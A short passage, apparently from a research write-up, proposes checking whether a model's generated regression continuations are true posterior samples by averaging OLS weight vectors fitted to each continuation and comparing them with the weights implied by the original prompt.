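An experimenter could partly check the second explanation with fairly little extra work by fitting OLS only to the 56 generated pairs in each continuation and averaging the resulting weight vectors. If the model is coherent, this average should equal the weight vector implied by its predictions on the original prompt, apart from sampling error. A clear difference would show that the continuations are not posterior samples. Agreement would not prove that they are, because the weight vectors could still vary too much or too little around the correct average.
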